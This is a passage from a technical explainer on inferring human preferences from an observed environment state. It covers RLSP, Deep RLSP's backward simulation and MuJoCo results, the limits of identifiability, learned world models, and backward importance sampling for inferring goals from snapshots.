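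They also argue, without proving it, that an account people would find reasonable must be much more complicated, because it would have to specify the strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

In the two-step vase room, a rational Alice with a weight of −1 on broken vases leaves the vase whole with probability 0.61. An Alice who wants it broken (a weight of +1) but systematically favours the worse action leaves it whole with the same probability, so even a year of observing her would not distinguish the two.

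RLSP avoids the problem by assuming that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. This fixes the planner, so the theorem no longer applies, but the theorem does show that the assumption can't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they think people must share some, because people often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. So the result is no reason to give up on inferring preferences. A designer can rule out an Alice who always works against herself. Ordinary cases such as Bob's procrastination are more worrying, because reasonable people could disagree about what he really wants.

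These ordinary errors are harder to notice from a single state. Recordings can at least show that a model fits badly. Skalse and Abate cite a finding by Orsini and colleagues that human data differ detectably from data generated by the standard models. But a Boltzmann-rational person has some chance of ending up in any state she could reach, so no single state can rule out the model.

Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) confirms that no record of behaviour can show whether Alice has reasons for actions that look random, but the answer affects what the robot should do. If Alice steps on the vase because she is hurrying to a crying child, the robot should sometimes do the same, but it should not if she does it for no reason.

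Richer data can separate some mistakes from preferences. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people with false beliefs about their environment, such as someone who thinks walking through one wall of a gridworld leads to the opposite side. This person overvalues the corners because they seem close to the goal. When people compare short stretches of behaviour, they weigh the reward along the way and the value they place on where each stretch ends. If two stretches end in the same state, that value cancels, and the comparison depends only on the reward along the way. The paper shows that enough comparisons can recover the reward despite the false beliefs, but a single observed state contains no comparisons.

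Alice may also have been learning as she went. If she moved in last month, the coffee machine may be in an awkward place because she hadn't yet found a better one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone improve over time. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring the person's reward and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. A household robot that sees only one state doesn't observe the improvement, so it can't tell which parts of the room date from Alice's first week.

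### Preferences that people did not put into the state

People also care about things they cannot affect, and RLSP learns nothing about those preferences. Shah's example is quasars, the extremely bright centres of distant galaxies, which look the same whatever people want. More data of the same kind would not help. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which studies what can be learned from observing several people in different environments, includes a negative result for variables that change independently of anyone's actions.

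Oxygen is a more serious case. People need it in the air, but as Shah and colleagues point out, the atmosphere contains it in spite of human action, so RLSP would not infer that anyone wants it there. The air suits people because evolution adapted them to it. The argument that a home suits its owner because the owner arranged it therefore does not cover preferences of this kind.

Shah adds that RLSP might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which would be the same problem as with the batteries. People burn fuel to keep warm, which raises carbon dioxide levels. If every warm house in the data came with more carbon dioxide, RLSP would assign some of the reward to warmth and some to carbon dioxide. Shah and colleagues think this limitation matters little for household robots, which can't change the atmosphere, but may matter for more capable systems.

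RLSP also assumes that one person produced the state. Suppose Alice likes the window open and Bob likes it closed, each with a weight of 2, and each sets it when passing. Whoever passes last leaves it as they prefer about 88% of the time. A robot that finds it closed will infer that the household likes closed windows, although it has only learned that Bob probably passed last. If Bob is home all day and Alice isn't, the window will usually be closed, and even a robot that looked every day would mistake Bob's greater opportunity to close it for a shared preference. In a larger group, the state reflects who had the power to shape it as well as what people wanted. The state is better evidence of a preference when several people share it. If ten people have crossed the room and the vase is still whole, that is good evidence that none of them wanted to break it.

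Finally, RLSP assumes that preferences don't change. If Alice became a vegetarian last week, there may still be meat in the freezer, and the robot will take it as evidence of what she wants now. Shah repeats Stuart Armstrong's view that human values are also underdefined and open to manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people assessed their own values. Where Alice has no settled preference, RLSP will still return a number, and a robot that acts on it may help form her preference.

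### Recording people instead

Many of these problems arise because a single state provides so little data. A reader of Shah's account of RLSP asked how the method compares with attaching recording devices to many people for months or years and running IRL on the recordings. Shah replied that, over the same period, using the recordings should work better because they contain far more data.

The reader then asked how RLSP and IRL from recordings would compare on equal budgets. RLSP can easily assume a longer past, while each further month of recording costs money and adds less than the month before. Shah still expected the recordings to win by a wide margin because they contain so much data. RLSP might have an advantage when a system maximises a slightly wrong reward, which tends to produce extreme ways of scoring well. Its reward mostly favours leaving things alone, so it may be harder to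 exploit. But RLSP is also much more fragile, because slight errors in its dynamics, features or list of possible actions lead to large errors in the reward. Shah guessed that this is less true of IRL from recordings, but expected both methods to do badly.

The dust example illustrates this fragility. A robot with a recording of Alice's month can see that she never did anything to make the vase dusty. A robot with only the final state has to infer what she did from its model of dust, so an error in that model can lead it to the wrong conclusion about Alice. Recordings have also proved useful at scale, at least for one narrow task. The Google Maps model of route preferences, which Rawat and Rust describe as the largest published application of IRL, has 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But that task has a well-mapped road network and a destination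 for every trip, and an evening at home has no equivalent of either.

Recordings would show whether Bob works late, but if he has free evenings, they could not show whether he is lazy or content. They would also reveal nothing about quasars and little about a vase that Alice never goes near.

The main argument for using the state is that the information in it is, as Lindner and colleagues describe it, effectively free. The robot has to look at the room anyway, and nobody needs to demonstrate anything, answer questions or live with a recorder. The room may also hold the results of ten years of living there, whereas a recorder captures only what happens after someone switches it on. A robot could therefore use the state on its first day, when it has nothing else to go on, and give it less weight as it sees more of what people do.

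## Simulating backwards with learned models

RLSP keeps running totals for every state the world could be in. That works in a gridworld, but not where positions and speeds vary continuously, because the states can't all be listed. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues replaced the exact sum over possible pasts with a sample of likely ones. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, starts at the observed state and steps backwards. At each step, neural networks infer the person's previous action and the state they took it in.

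### Sampling a past one step at a time

RLSP's exact gradient averages the IRL gradients of all the pasts that fit the observed state, weighting each by its probability. An algorithm that can sample pasts with those probabilities can approximate this gradient by averaging the IRL gradients of a large sample. Simulating forwards from a guessed starting state is a poor way to sample them, because almost no simulation would end in exactly the observed state.

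The Markov property allows the algorithm to work in the other direction. Once the state at time $t+1$ is fixed, nothing that happened later gives any further information about time $t$. The probability of a past therefore splits into factors that run backwards:

$$p(\tau \mid s_0, \theta) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} p(a_t \mid s_{t+1}, \theta)\; p(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)$$

The first factor is the inverse policy, the probability that a given action led to the state that followed. The second is the inverse dynamics, the probability that the action was taken in a given state. (Roboticists more often use "inverse dynamics" for a model that takes two successive states and returns the action between them.) Starting at $s_0$ and sampling from the two factors in turn produces one complete past.

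Suppose the robot finds the vase broken in the two-step vase room and currently assumes that Alice is indifferent. The inverse policy gives a probability of 2/3 that her last action was stepping on the vase and 1/3 that it was walking past. If she walked past, the vase must already have been broken. If she stepped on it, the inverse dynamics give equal chances that it was whole or broken beforehand. Multiplying these probabilities gives each of the three possible pasts a probability of 1/3, as the exact calculation does.

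### Backward counts minus forward counts

For each sampled past, Deep RLSP needs the gradient that Maximum Causal Entropy IRL would use for a full demonstration. Lindner and colleagues drop the term that corrects for outcomes Alice did not choose, which biases the estimate unless the world is close to deterministic. A difference of feature counts remains:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward from } s_0}\left[\, \sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s_t) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward from } s_{-T}}\left[\, \sum_{t=-T}^{0} f(s'_t) \right] \right]$$

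The algorithm estimates it in three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from the observed state and add up the features along the way.
2. From the starting states that these simulations reach, simulate forwards under the current policy and add up the features again.
3. Subtract the second total from the first.

The two totals can differ even though the backward models are the inverses of the forward ones. Every backward simulation has to pass through the observed state, while a forward simulation can end anywhere. Suppose the vase is whole in the observed state, but the current weight, $\theta = +1$, implies that Alice wants it broken. Every backward simulation has zero time steps with a broken vase. The forward simulations average 1.74, because an Alice with that weight would usually break it. The gradient is therefore $-1.74$, and the weight falls. When the current weights explain the observed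 state well, the two totals are nearly equal and the weights stop changing.

### The models and the training loop

Deep RLSP needs a collection of recorded behaviour in the environment to learn from, but no person has to supply it. In most of their tests, Lindner and colleagues used a simulated body making random movements. The algorithm learns four models:

- **The features** come from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one encodes each state as a list of numbers and the other reconstructs the state from that list. The list has 30 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Learning the features separately keeps the algorithm from settling on a degenerate reward for the observed state alone.
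- **The inverse dynamics** are a network that receives a state and the action that led to it, and predicts how the previous state differed.
- **The policy** comes from soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning method that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. This makes the policy approximately Boltzmann-rational.
- **The inverse policy** is a network that outputs a mixture of five bell curves over possible actions, because several different actions may have led to the same state.

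The physics simulator supplies the forward dynamics, so the algorithm doesn't learn them. It learns the features and the inverse dynamics once, at the start. The policy and the inverse policy depend on the reward weights, so the algorithm updates both before each change to the weights. For the half-cheetah, one of the simulated bodies, it trains the policy with SAC for 10,000 more steps each time, retrains the inverse policy, and simulates 200 trajectories to estimate the gradient. If there are several observed states, it averages their gradients.

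The horizon starts at $T = 1$ and grows by one whenever the gradient becomes small or ten updates have passed, until it reaches 10. Lindner and colleagues found this gradual lengthening crucial. Each backward step starts from the previous step's prediction, so errors build up, and it is much easier to make short backward and forward simulations agree than long ones.

The algorithm also stores all its simulated trajectories and reuses them as training data. Those from the backward model may contain physically impossible transitions, so before storing a transition, the algorithm places the simulator in the earlier state, applies the action, and records the state that results.

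### What the inverse models leave out

In principle, both inverse models depend on where Alice began. Bayes' rule shows why for the inverse dynamics. If $s$ is the state at time $t$, $a$ the action Alice took there and $s'$ the state that followed, then

$$p(s \mid a, s') \;\propto\; P(s' \mid s, a)\; p_t(s)\; \pi_t(a \mid s)$$

The factor $p_t(s)$ is the probability that Alice was in state $s$ at that time, which depends on the starting distribution. Accounting for it would require training both inverse models only on trajectories of length $T$ that began in states drawn from that distribution. Lindner and colleagues instead train them on whatever trajectories are available. This way, the training data includes the kinds of states the models will be applied to, the horizon can grow during training, and the method works even when the starting distribution is unknown.

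A drawback of simulating backwards is that the robot can no longer use what it knows about the starting state. If it knows that the vase began whole and now finds it broken, the gradient at $\theta = 0$ is 0.42, which favours Alice wanting it broken. If the vase could equally well have started broken, the gradient is only 0.18, because a past that begins with a broken vase has three broken time steps whether simulated backwards or forwards, and so adds nothing to the difference between the two. Lindner and colleagues tried to partly correct for this by giving more weight to backward simulations whose starting states resembled ones drawn from the known distribution, but this made little difference in their tests.

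The formula also contains Alice's policy, so the inverse dynamics should change with the reward weights, but Deep RLSP trains its inverse dynamics model only once. In the vase room, if the vase is now broken and Alice's last action was to step on it, the chance that it was whole beforehand is 0.5 if she is indifferent and 0.73 if $\theta = -1$. A model fitted to an indifferent Alice would still give 0.5 when $\theta = -1$, so the past in which she broke the vase late would make up 39% of the samples instead of 58%.

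This matters little when each state and action could have come from only one earlier state. Lindner and colleagues suspect that their physics simulator nearly meets this condition, because a network that could represent several possible previous states did no better than one that predicted a single state. It matters more for breakages and spills, since many earlier states can lead to the same mess.

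The random data cause another difficulty. The states that reveal most about a person's wishes are generally ones that aimless behaviour rarely reaches, so an inverse model trained on such behaviour will be weakest there. In a plain account of the work, Lindner and colleagues give the example of an elaborate house of cards, which any visitor would take care not to knock over. A robot moving at random would never build one, so its recordings would not show how one comes about. The problem arose in the simplest test, where the robot has to balance a pole. The pole fell so quickly under random actions that the data included no examples of a balanced one, and Lindner and colleagues had to add recordings of an expert.

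### Tests on simulated bodies

Lindner and colleagues first ran Deep RLSP in the gridworlds from the 2019 paper. They kept the hand-written features because nothing about a particular door would lead an autoencoder to learn a feature for it. Deep RLSP behaved like the exact algorithm in every gridworld, including the one with the far-away vase. To combine the inferred reward with the specified one, they raised the weight on the inferred reward from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. This worked because they knew that the specified rewards alone would cause bad behaviour.

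The main tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and three bodies: a cart balancing a pole (the inverted pendulum), a flat two-legged runner (the half-cheetah) and a single hopping leg (the hopper). For each task, Lindner and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward with SAC and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its runs. Deep RLSP inferred a reward from those states alone. The researchers then trained a new policy on the inferred reward, usually for two million steps, and scored it by the true reward. A MuJoCo state includes the speed of every joint as well as its position, so it contains more information than a photograph.

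No earlier method learned a policy from a single state, so the experiments compared Deep RLSP with three substitutes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy alongside a classifier that is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, and rewards the policy when the classifier mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. For each state that Deep RLSP received, GAIL received a state, the expert's action and the state that followed. The other two methods are ablations of Deep RLSP with the simulated past removed. AverageFeatures rewards the robot for having features similar to those of the observed state, or to the average features if there are several observed states. Waypoints rewards it for being close to any one of the observed states, so with a single state it is the same as AverageFeatures.

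The table gives the average score over three random seeds, with the standard error in brackets.

| Task (expert's score) | States | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | Waypoints | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (1,000) | 1 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | – | 1,000 (0) |
| | 10 | 335 (333) | 3 (1) | 4 (1) | 1,000 (0) |
| | 50 | 339 (331) | 6 (4) | 3.7 (0.3) | 1,000 (0) |
| Half-cheetah, forward (13,236) | 1 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | – | −288 (55) |
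| | 10 | 6,917 (421) | 6,245 (2,352) | −10 (23) | −296 (172) |
| | 50 | 6,078 (589) | 4,504 (2,970) | −126 (38) | −54 (295) |
| Half-cheetah, backward (13,361) | 1 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | – | −335 (46) |
| | 10 | 7,917 (249) | 12,829 (651) | −80 (388) | −283 (45) |
| | 50 | 7,588 (171) | 11,616 (178) | −509 (87) | 2,113 (1,015) |
| Hopper, episode ends at a fall (3,274) | 1 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | – | 991 (9) |
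| | 10 | 47 (21) | 159 (126) | 58 (7) | 813 (200) |
| | 50 | 72 (1) | 65 (36) | 14 (4) | 501 (227) |
| Hopper, falls cost a penalty (3,363) | 1 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | – | 990 (9) |
| | 10 | 2,998 (62) | 3,103 (64) | 709 (133) | 784 (229) |
| | 50 | 1,667 (737) | 2,078 (581) | 1,612 (785) | 508 (259) |

Given one state in the half-cheetah tests, Deep RLSP learned to run in the right direction and reached 35 to 43% of the expert's score. GAIL mostly failed to run, even though it was given the expert's actions. Ten states gave better and much steadier results than one, but fifty gave no further improvement.

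The pendulum average of 303, with a standard error of 299 over three runs, means that one run succeeded with a score of about 900 and the other two scored almost nothing. The scores with 10 and 50 states have the same pattern. Weighting the simulations by their starting states raised the average with 10 states from 335 to 667, which reflects two successful runs out of three instead of one. GAIL balanced the pole in every run.

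The two hopper evaluations score the same policies. Deep RLSP's hopper hopped but often fell forward, which ended the episode. GAIL's hopper stood still or toppled slowly, and scored higher because its episodes lasted longer. Lindner and colleagues noticed this mismatch between behavior and score when they watched videos of the policies, and added the second evaluation to remove it.

The AverageFeatures baseline beat Deep RLSP in nine of the 12 comparisons outside the pendulum, even though it doesn't try to infer what happened before the observed state. On backward running from one state, it scored 12,443, close to the expert's 13,361 and well above Deep RLSP's 5,730. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a single state specifies running very well. The state includes the body's speed, so a robot that tries to stay similar to it has to keep moving at that speed. In such a task, the observed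 state is nearly a goal, and reasoning about the past mainly adds opportunities for error.

The gridworlds are a fairer model of a home in this respect, and AverageFeatures failed in several of them. It gave the vase no weight because the feature counts broken vases and the observed count was zero. In the batteries world, it rewarded the robot for keeping the remaining battery because the observed state had one. In the apples world, the robot picked apples but avoided the furthest tree because AverageFeatures also rewarded it for staying where it was.

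### Balancing and jumping from a few states

Lindner and colleagues then looked for behaviour that is harder to describe with a reward. They ran an algorithm that discovers distinct skills without a reward, and kept the two half-cheetah skills that were not some form of running. In one, the cheetah balances on its front leg and moves slowly forward, and in the other it makes large leaps.

From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg fairly well, though the cheetah moved more erratically than under the original policy and sometimes dropped back to its feet or fell over. Neither ablation produced behavior resembling the original skill. GAIL also learned a reasonable policy from one transition, with the cheetah resting on its head as well as its leg, but the policies it learned from 10 or 50 transitions did not look like balancing.

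Deep RLSP needed more data to learn jumping than balancing. It hopped erratically when given one state, made slightly bigger jumps with ten, and came relatively close to the original jump with fifty. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the balancing state is more informative because its low speeds rule out other explanations, such as a flip. A body moving fast through the air could be partway through many different jumps.

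These judgements come from watching videos. To measure similarity, the researchers also trained a small network to tell short stretches of the learned behaviour from the original, expecting closer imitations to take longer to detect. The test was inconclusive because the learning curves hardly differed between Deep RLSP and the other methods, including the ablations, whose behaviour looked nothing like the original.

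The balancing result also comes from SAC's policy at the end of the training loop. When Lindner and colleagues trained a new policy thoroughly on the learned reward, it tended to fall over or flip forwards. The learned reward therefore produced worse behaviour under heavy optimisation than under light optimisation. More policy training per reward update reduced this gap in early trials, but they lacked the resources for a full test.

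### What did not work in 2021

A horizon of up to 30 steps gave worse results than a horizon of 10. Trajectories from the inverse dynamics model looked reasonable for about ten steps, but then the errors grew quickly. Lindner and colleagues think the balancing cheetah eventually fell because the horizon was only ten steps. Ten steps of a physics simulation cover only a moment of movement, but the evidence in a home may have built up over years.

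The method also failed when a learned model replaced the simulator. The reward and policy worked inside the learned model but did not transfer to the real environment (here, MuJoCo itself). The same thing happened with a recurrent model that learned the features and dynamics together. Retraining the inverse dynamics and the features during the main loop did not help, and sometimes made the results much worse, apparently because the other models relied on features that kept changing.

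### Learned models of the world since then

The failure with learned forward dynamics now looks less fundamental. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft using only previously recorded data. It practises entirely inside a learned model of the game.

In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards on real robot arms, which is closer to the household robot's problem. Their method, MPAIL2, receives recordings of the arm doing the task under a person's control, but no actions, rewards or simulator. In under 40 minutes of practice, it learned to pick up and place an object with 82% success at its best checkpoint and 68% at its last. A standard imitation method that was also given the actions reached 12%. On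 the real arms, the versions without a learned model of the dynamics never succeeded.

Unlike Deep RLSP, which learned its forward model from the initial recordings alone, MPAIL2 keeps updating its model as the robot acts, so the robot can discover that a plan fails in reality. MPAIL2 also had ten demonstrations of the pick-and-place task, with about a thousand transitions in total, so its results do not show that a single state would be enough.

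Researchers have also made progress on long simulations. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared ways of training a model that predicts how simulated robot tasks unfold. An older design's predictions began to go wrong after about 50 steps and were badly corrupted by 100. A new training method reduced these errors, and longer simulations then produced better policies within the range tested. Errors still accumulate. *World Models* (2026), a survey, cites a bound in which the error in predicted reward grows in proportion to both the length of the simulation and the error per step. It also describes a method that lengthened its simulations from 1 step to 25 during training, much as Deep RLSP lengthens its horizon. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner may exploit a model's mistakes and choose plans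 that could not work in reality, and finds that no existing remedy eliminates the problem.

All of this is about predicting forwards in time. Using backward models to reconstruct the past has received less attention. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) trains a model to predict the previous state, to show users how the world would have had to differ for another action to be right. *Σ-LeWM* (2026) trains a backward model only to improve the forward model's representation of states, and does not use the backward model after training.

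The most relevant result comes from *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026). Its model has a structure based on classical mechanics, so the same learned equations can run forwards or backwards in time. On video of simulated pendulums, the model recovered earlier positions about as accurately as it predicted later ones, and it stayed well above chance for 20 steps, twice the horizon at which Deep RLSP's inverse dynamics began to fail.

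But LeHami was given the recorded actions, which a household robot would have to infer with an inverse policy. Its structure also prevents two different states from merging into one. This makes the model reversible, but it also means the model can't represent a vase that ends up broken whether it was whole or broken before. Yalovetzky and colleagues note a related limit for systems with heavy friction and have not yet tested the model on objects that touch, though both are common in homes.

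### Policies without retraining

Deep RLSP's computing cost comes partly from running SAC again after every change to the weights. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained one policy for a humanoid robot that can pursue many different rewards without further training. The policy takes a list of numbers, $z$, as an extra input. During training in simulation, the system learns a function $B$ that summarises each state. To pursue a reward $r$, the robot takes a sample of stored states and averages their summaries, each multiplied by its reward:

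$$z_r = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(s_i)\, B(s_i)$$

On a real robot, this produced walking, sitting, crouching and arm-raising from simple reward functions, and the robot could combine these behaviours by adding their rewards. A similar model could give Deep RLSP an approximate policy for each new set of weights almost immediately. However, on reward tasks, the version built for the real robot scored about 26% below an idealised version that had full information in an unvaried simulation. Its training also pushes it towards movements recorded from people, so it would only roughly approximate a Boltzmann-rational Alice.

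The same robot can adopt a pose from a single example when $z$ is set to the summary of the target state. This resembles AverageFeatures, which also rewards similarity to one state in a learned set of features. Rewarding similarity works well when someone has picked the pose as a target, but nobody chose the observed state as one.

### Inferring a goal from very little behaviour

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, infer what a demonstrator wants from one demonstration, by assuming that the demonstrator is trying to reach some goal state $g$. Their method, contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, first practises reaching goals that it sets for itself, without demonstrations or rewards. It then learns to work out the goal from the resulting trajectories. The probability it tries to match is

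$$p(g \mid \tau) \;\propto\; p(g)\, \exp\Big( \sum_t r_g(s_t, a_t) - \ln Z_g \Big)$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for reaching $g$, and $Z_g$ measures how much of that reward trajectories collect in general. Subtracting $\ln Z_g$ accounts for how hard each goal is to reach. Time spent in a place is weak evidence of wanting to be there if almost any behaviour leads there.

Wantlin and colleagues use a two-state example to prove that a method without this correction can infer the wrong reward. Suppose a person starts in a hall and wants to be in the garden. At each step they can stay in the hall or try the door, which is stiff and opens only half the time. If each later step counts half as much as the one before, the person spends two thirds of the discounted time in the hall, even if they try the door at every step. A method that rewards states in proportion to the time spent there would infer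 that the person likes the hall, and would have the robot stay in it. This criticism applies to an earlier imitation method that uses the same kind of representation as BFM-Zero. AverageFeatures also lacks the correction, but Deep RLSP has a counterpart in its forward simulations, which measure how much of each feature the current policy would produce anyway.

In one experiment, Wantlin and colleagues used only the last state of each demonstration and took it as the goal. Their method imitated the expert well on three simulated tasks, far better than the earlier method did. In all three, the agent can reach its goal and stay there. They caution that the last state may not be enough when the goal is momentary, such as tossing a ball to a certain height. Deep RLSP had the same difficulty with jumping. To imitate running, jumping and flipping, they had to include the body's speed in the goal.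 The method still needs a simulator.

*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) likewise needs only one expert trajectory, and only its states. It compares the robot's states with the expert's using a learned distance that reflects how the environment changes, which worked better than ordinary geometric distance. Such a distance might also improve AverageFeatures, since a room with a broken vase can look very similar to one with a whole vase even though no action can make the broken vase whole again. But even one trajectory shows the order of events, which a single observed state does not.

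Lindner and colleagues point out a further obstacle that better models alone will not remove, which is that the human and the robot may have different bodies. In their MuJoCo tests, the "human" and the robot were the same simulated body, so the policy inferred for the past could also control the robot. MPAIL2's demonstrations also show the robot arm itself. A household robot has a different body from Alice and can't copy her movements, so it would have to plan with the inferred reward. In Lindner and colleagues' balancing test, thoroughly optimising that reward gave worse behaviour than using the inferred policy.

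## Inference from a snapshot taken partway, in models and in people

A robot may switch on as Alice is walking past the sofa and not know where she came from, where she is going or how long she has been walking. Or it may find only cookie crumbs on the floor after she has left the room. RLSP suits neither case, because it takes the horizon as given and assumes that Alice's plan ended when the robot looked.

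Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, treat the unknown as a goal instead of a set of reward weights. Alice wants to reach one place, such as the kitchen, and only arriving there earns her a reward. The observer has a list of places she might be heading for. The observed state is now a point on her way and not the last state of her trajectory, so call it $x$ instead of $s_0$. Bayes' rule gives a posterior over goals:

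$$p(g \mid x) \propto p(x \mid g)\, p(g)$$

With three possible goals, the answer is a probability for each one. Chandra and colleagues were mainly interested in how people make this kind of inference. For example, a reader can tell from one panel of a comic book what the characters are doing and what they will probably do next.

### A snapshot from a random point on the way

The likelihood sums over every starting state $s$ and every path $\pi$ from there to the goal:

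$$p(x \mid g) = \sum_{s} p(s) \sum_{\pi \text{ from } s \text{ to } g} p(\pi \mid s, g)\, \frac{\mathbb{1}[x \in \pi]}{|\pi|}$$

The sum includes paths of every length, so nobody has to choose a horizon. The probability that Alice takes a given path, $p(\pi \mid s, g)$, comes from the same Boltzmann-rational rule that RLSP uses. The fraction is the probability that the snapshot shows her at $x$. It is zero if the path never passes through $x$. Otherwise it is one divided by the path's length, because Chandra and colleagues assume the snapshot was equally likely to have been taken at any point on the path.

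Suppose Alice is at the sofa. The path to the kitchen has 4 steps, the path to the balcony has 10, and both pass the sofa once. A random snapshot would show her there with probability 1/4 on a trip to the kitchen and 1/10 on a trip to the balcony. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she is going to the kitchen is now 0.25/(0.25 + 0.10), or 71%. The kitchen is more likely because the shorter path has fewer other places where the snapshot could have shown her.

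This assumption works well for a pile of crumbs, if Alice drops exactly one pile on each trip, but less well for a robot that switches on at a random moment of the day. If she makes both trips equally often, she spends ten steps on the way to the balcony for every four on the way to the kitchen, so the robot is 2.5 times as likely to catch her on a balcony trip. This cancels the advantage of the shorter path, so seeing her at the sofa leaves each goal at 50%. The formula gives this answer with a prior that favours the balcony by 10 to 4, but not with a uniform prior.

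### Simulating forwards wastes most of the samples

The sum has infinitely many terms, since Alice could wander for any length of time before reaching her goal. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, approximated the same kind of sum by rejection sampling. They studied rooms of 7 by 7 squares with up to three doors, three possible goals and a pile of crumbs that somebody had dropped on the way. Their program picks a door and a goal at random and simulates a walk between them. The walk scores one divided by its length if it crosses the crumbs, and zero otherwise. The average score over many walks estimates the likelihood.

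The method is simple and gives the right answer with enough walks, but it has the same weakness as Kangasrääsiö and Kaski's Monte Carlo estimate, because most walks miss the crumbs and add nothing to the average. For each room, Lopez-Brau and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of door and goal and simulated 1,000 walks for each pair. That makes a million walks per room, or about 333,000 for each of the three goals.

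### Tracing paths backwards from the snapshot

Chandra and colleagues took a better method from computer graphics. To render a scene, a program must calculate how much light reaches each point of a virtual camera's film. Most rays that leave a lamp never enter the camera, so the program starts at the camera and traces rays backwards until they reach a lamp. Similarly, an observer can start at the snapshot and trace Alice's path backwards to a place where she might have begun.

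Every path through the observed state $x$ consists of a past that ends at $x$ and a future that begins there. The algorithm samples the two parts separately, so every path it produces passes through $x$. For each candidate goal $g$, it draws one sample as follows.

1. **Simulate the future.** Start at $x$, simulate Alice walking until she reaches $g$, and count the steps.
2. **Decide whether to stop.** Return to $x$ with a weight of $w = 1$. With probability $1/d$, stop and treat the current state as the place where she began. Otherwise, divide $w$ by $1 - 1/d$ and go on.
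3. **Take one step into the past.** Choose a previous state $s'$ with some probability $q(s')$, favouring states from which Alice would probably have moved to the current state $s$ if she wanted $g$. Multiply $w$ by $P(s' \to s \mid g)/q(s')$ and return to step 2.
4. **Record the result.** When the path stops at a state $s$, the sample's estimate of the likelihood is

$$\hat{p}(x \mid g) = \frac{d\; w\; p(s)}{|\pi_{\text{past}}| + |\pi_{\text{future}}|}$$

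The observer averages these estimates over several samples, does the same for the other goals, multiplies each average by the goal's prior and scales the results to add up to one.

The sampler picks likely pasts more often, and the weight in step 3 corrects for this, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose Alice could have moved to the sofa from the hall, with probability 0.9, or from the window, with probability 0.1. (These are probabilities of moves from two different places, so they need not add up to one.) If the sampler picks the hall 75% of the time, the weights are 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 for the hall and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 for the window. The average weight is $0.75 \times 1.2 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 1$, which equals the sum 0.9 + 0.1 used in an exact calculation. If the sampler picked each place half the time, the average would be the same, but the weights would vary more from sample to sample.

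The random stopping rule in step 2 is called Russian roulette. It allows a past of any length, and the weights compensate for long paths being sampled less often. A fixed limit on length would leave out all longer paths and bias the estimate. With $d = 5$, the sampler takes exactly two steps back with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$, so such a path gets a factor of $1/0.128 = 5/(0.8 \times 0.8) \approx 7.8$. Changing $d$ therefore affects how noisy the estimate is but not its average.

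Walking backwards still fails if the possible starting places are few and far apart. Chandra and colleagues give the example of someone who started from a red house somewhere in a city. A random backward path may never stop at a red house. The algorithm can therefore first simulate some walks forwards from red houses and store the states they pass through. When a backward path reaches one of these states, the algorithm joins the path to the stored walk, which supplies the earlier steps.

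The sampler also needs a prediction of how Alice would act in the states it visits. Computing her policy for every state would undo much of the saving in computation. When she has a single goal, the program instead uses A\*, a standard search method, to find the cost of reaching the goal from only the states that come up, and it assigns higher probability to moves that reduce this cost. Adding a wing to the house that Alice would have no reason to enter therefore requires little extra computation.

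### How much faster it is

In a grid of 4 by 4 squares, Chandra and colleagues computed the likelihood of every square with 25,000 samples from each method, and the results were indistinguishable. They then compared the methods at only ten samples for each goal, on three kinds of task:

- **Grid:** someone in a 7-by-7 grid is heading for one of three gems, having come in through one of two doors or having started anywhere.
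- **Keys:** the grid has 8 by 8 squares, and locked doors block the gems, so the person has to fetch the right key first.
- **Blocks:** someone was spelling a word with six lettered blocks when a fire alarm made them leave, and the observer has to work out the word from the unfinished stacks.

The table gives the total variation distance between each method's posterior and a reference posterior, averaged over 100 trials. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two posteriors assign to each goal. It is 0 if the posteriors are the same and 1 if no goal has positive probability in both.

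| Task | Rejection sampling | Backward sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, two doors | 0.063 | 0.026 |
| Grid, starting anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 |
| Keys, holding no key | 0.409 | 0.108 |
| Keys, holding the pink key | 0.388 | 0.157 |
| Keys, holding the green key | 0.381 | 0.119 |
| Blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 |

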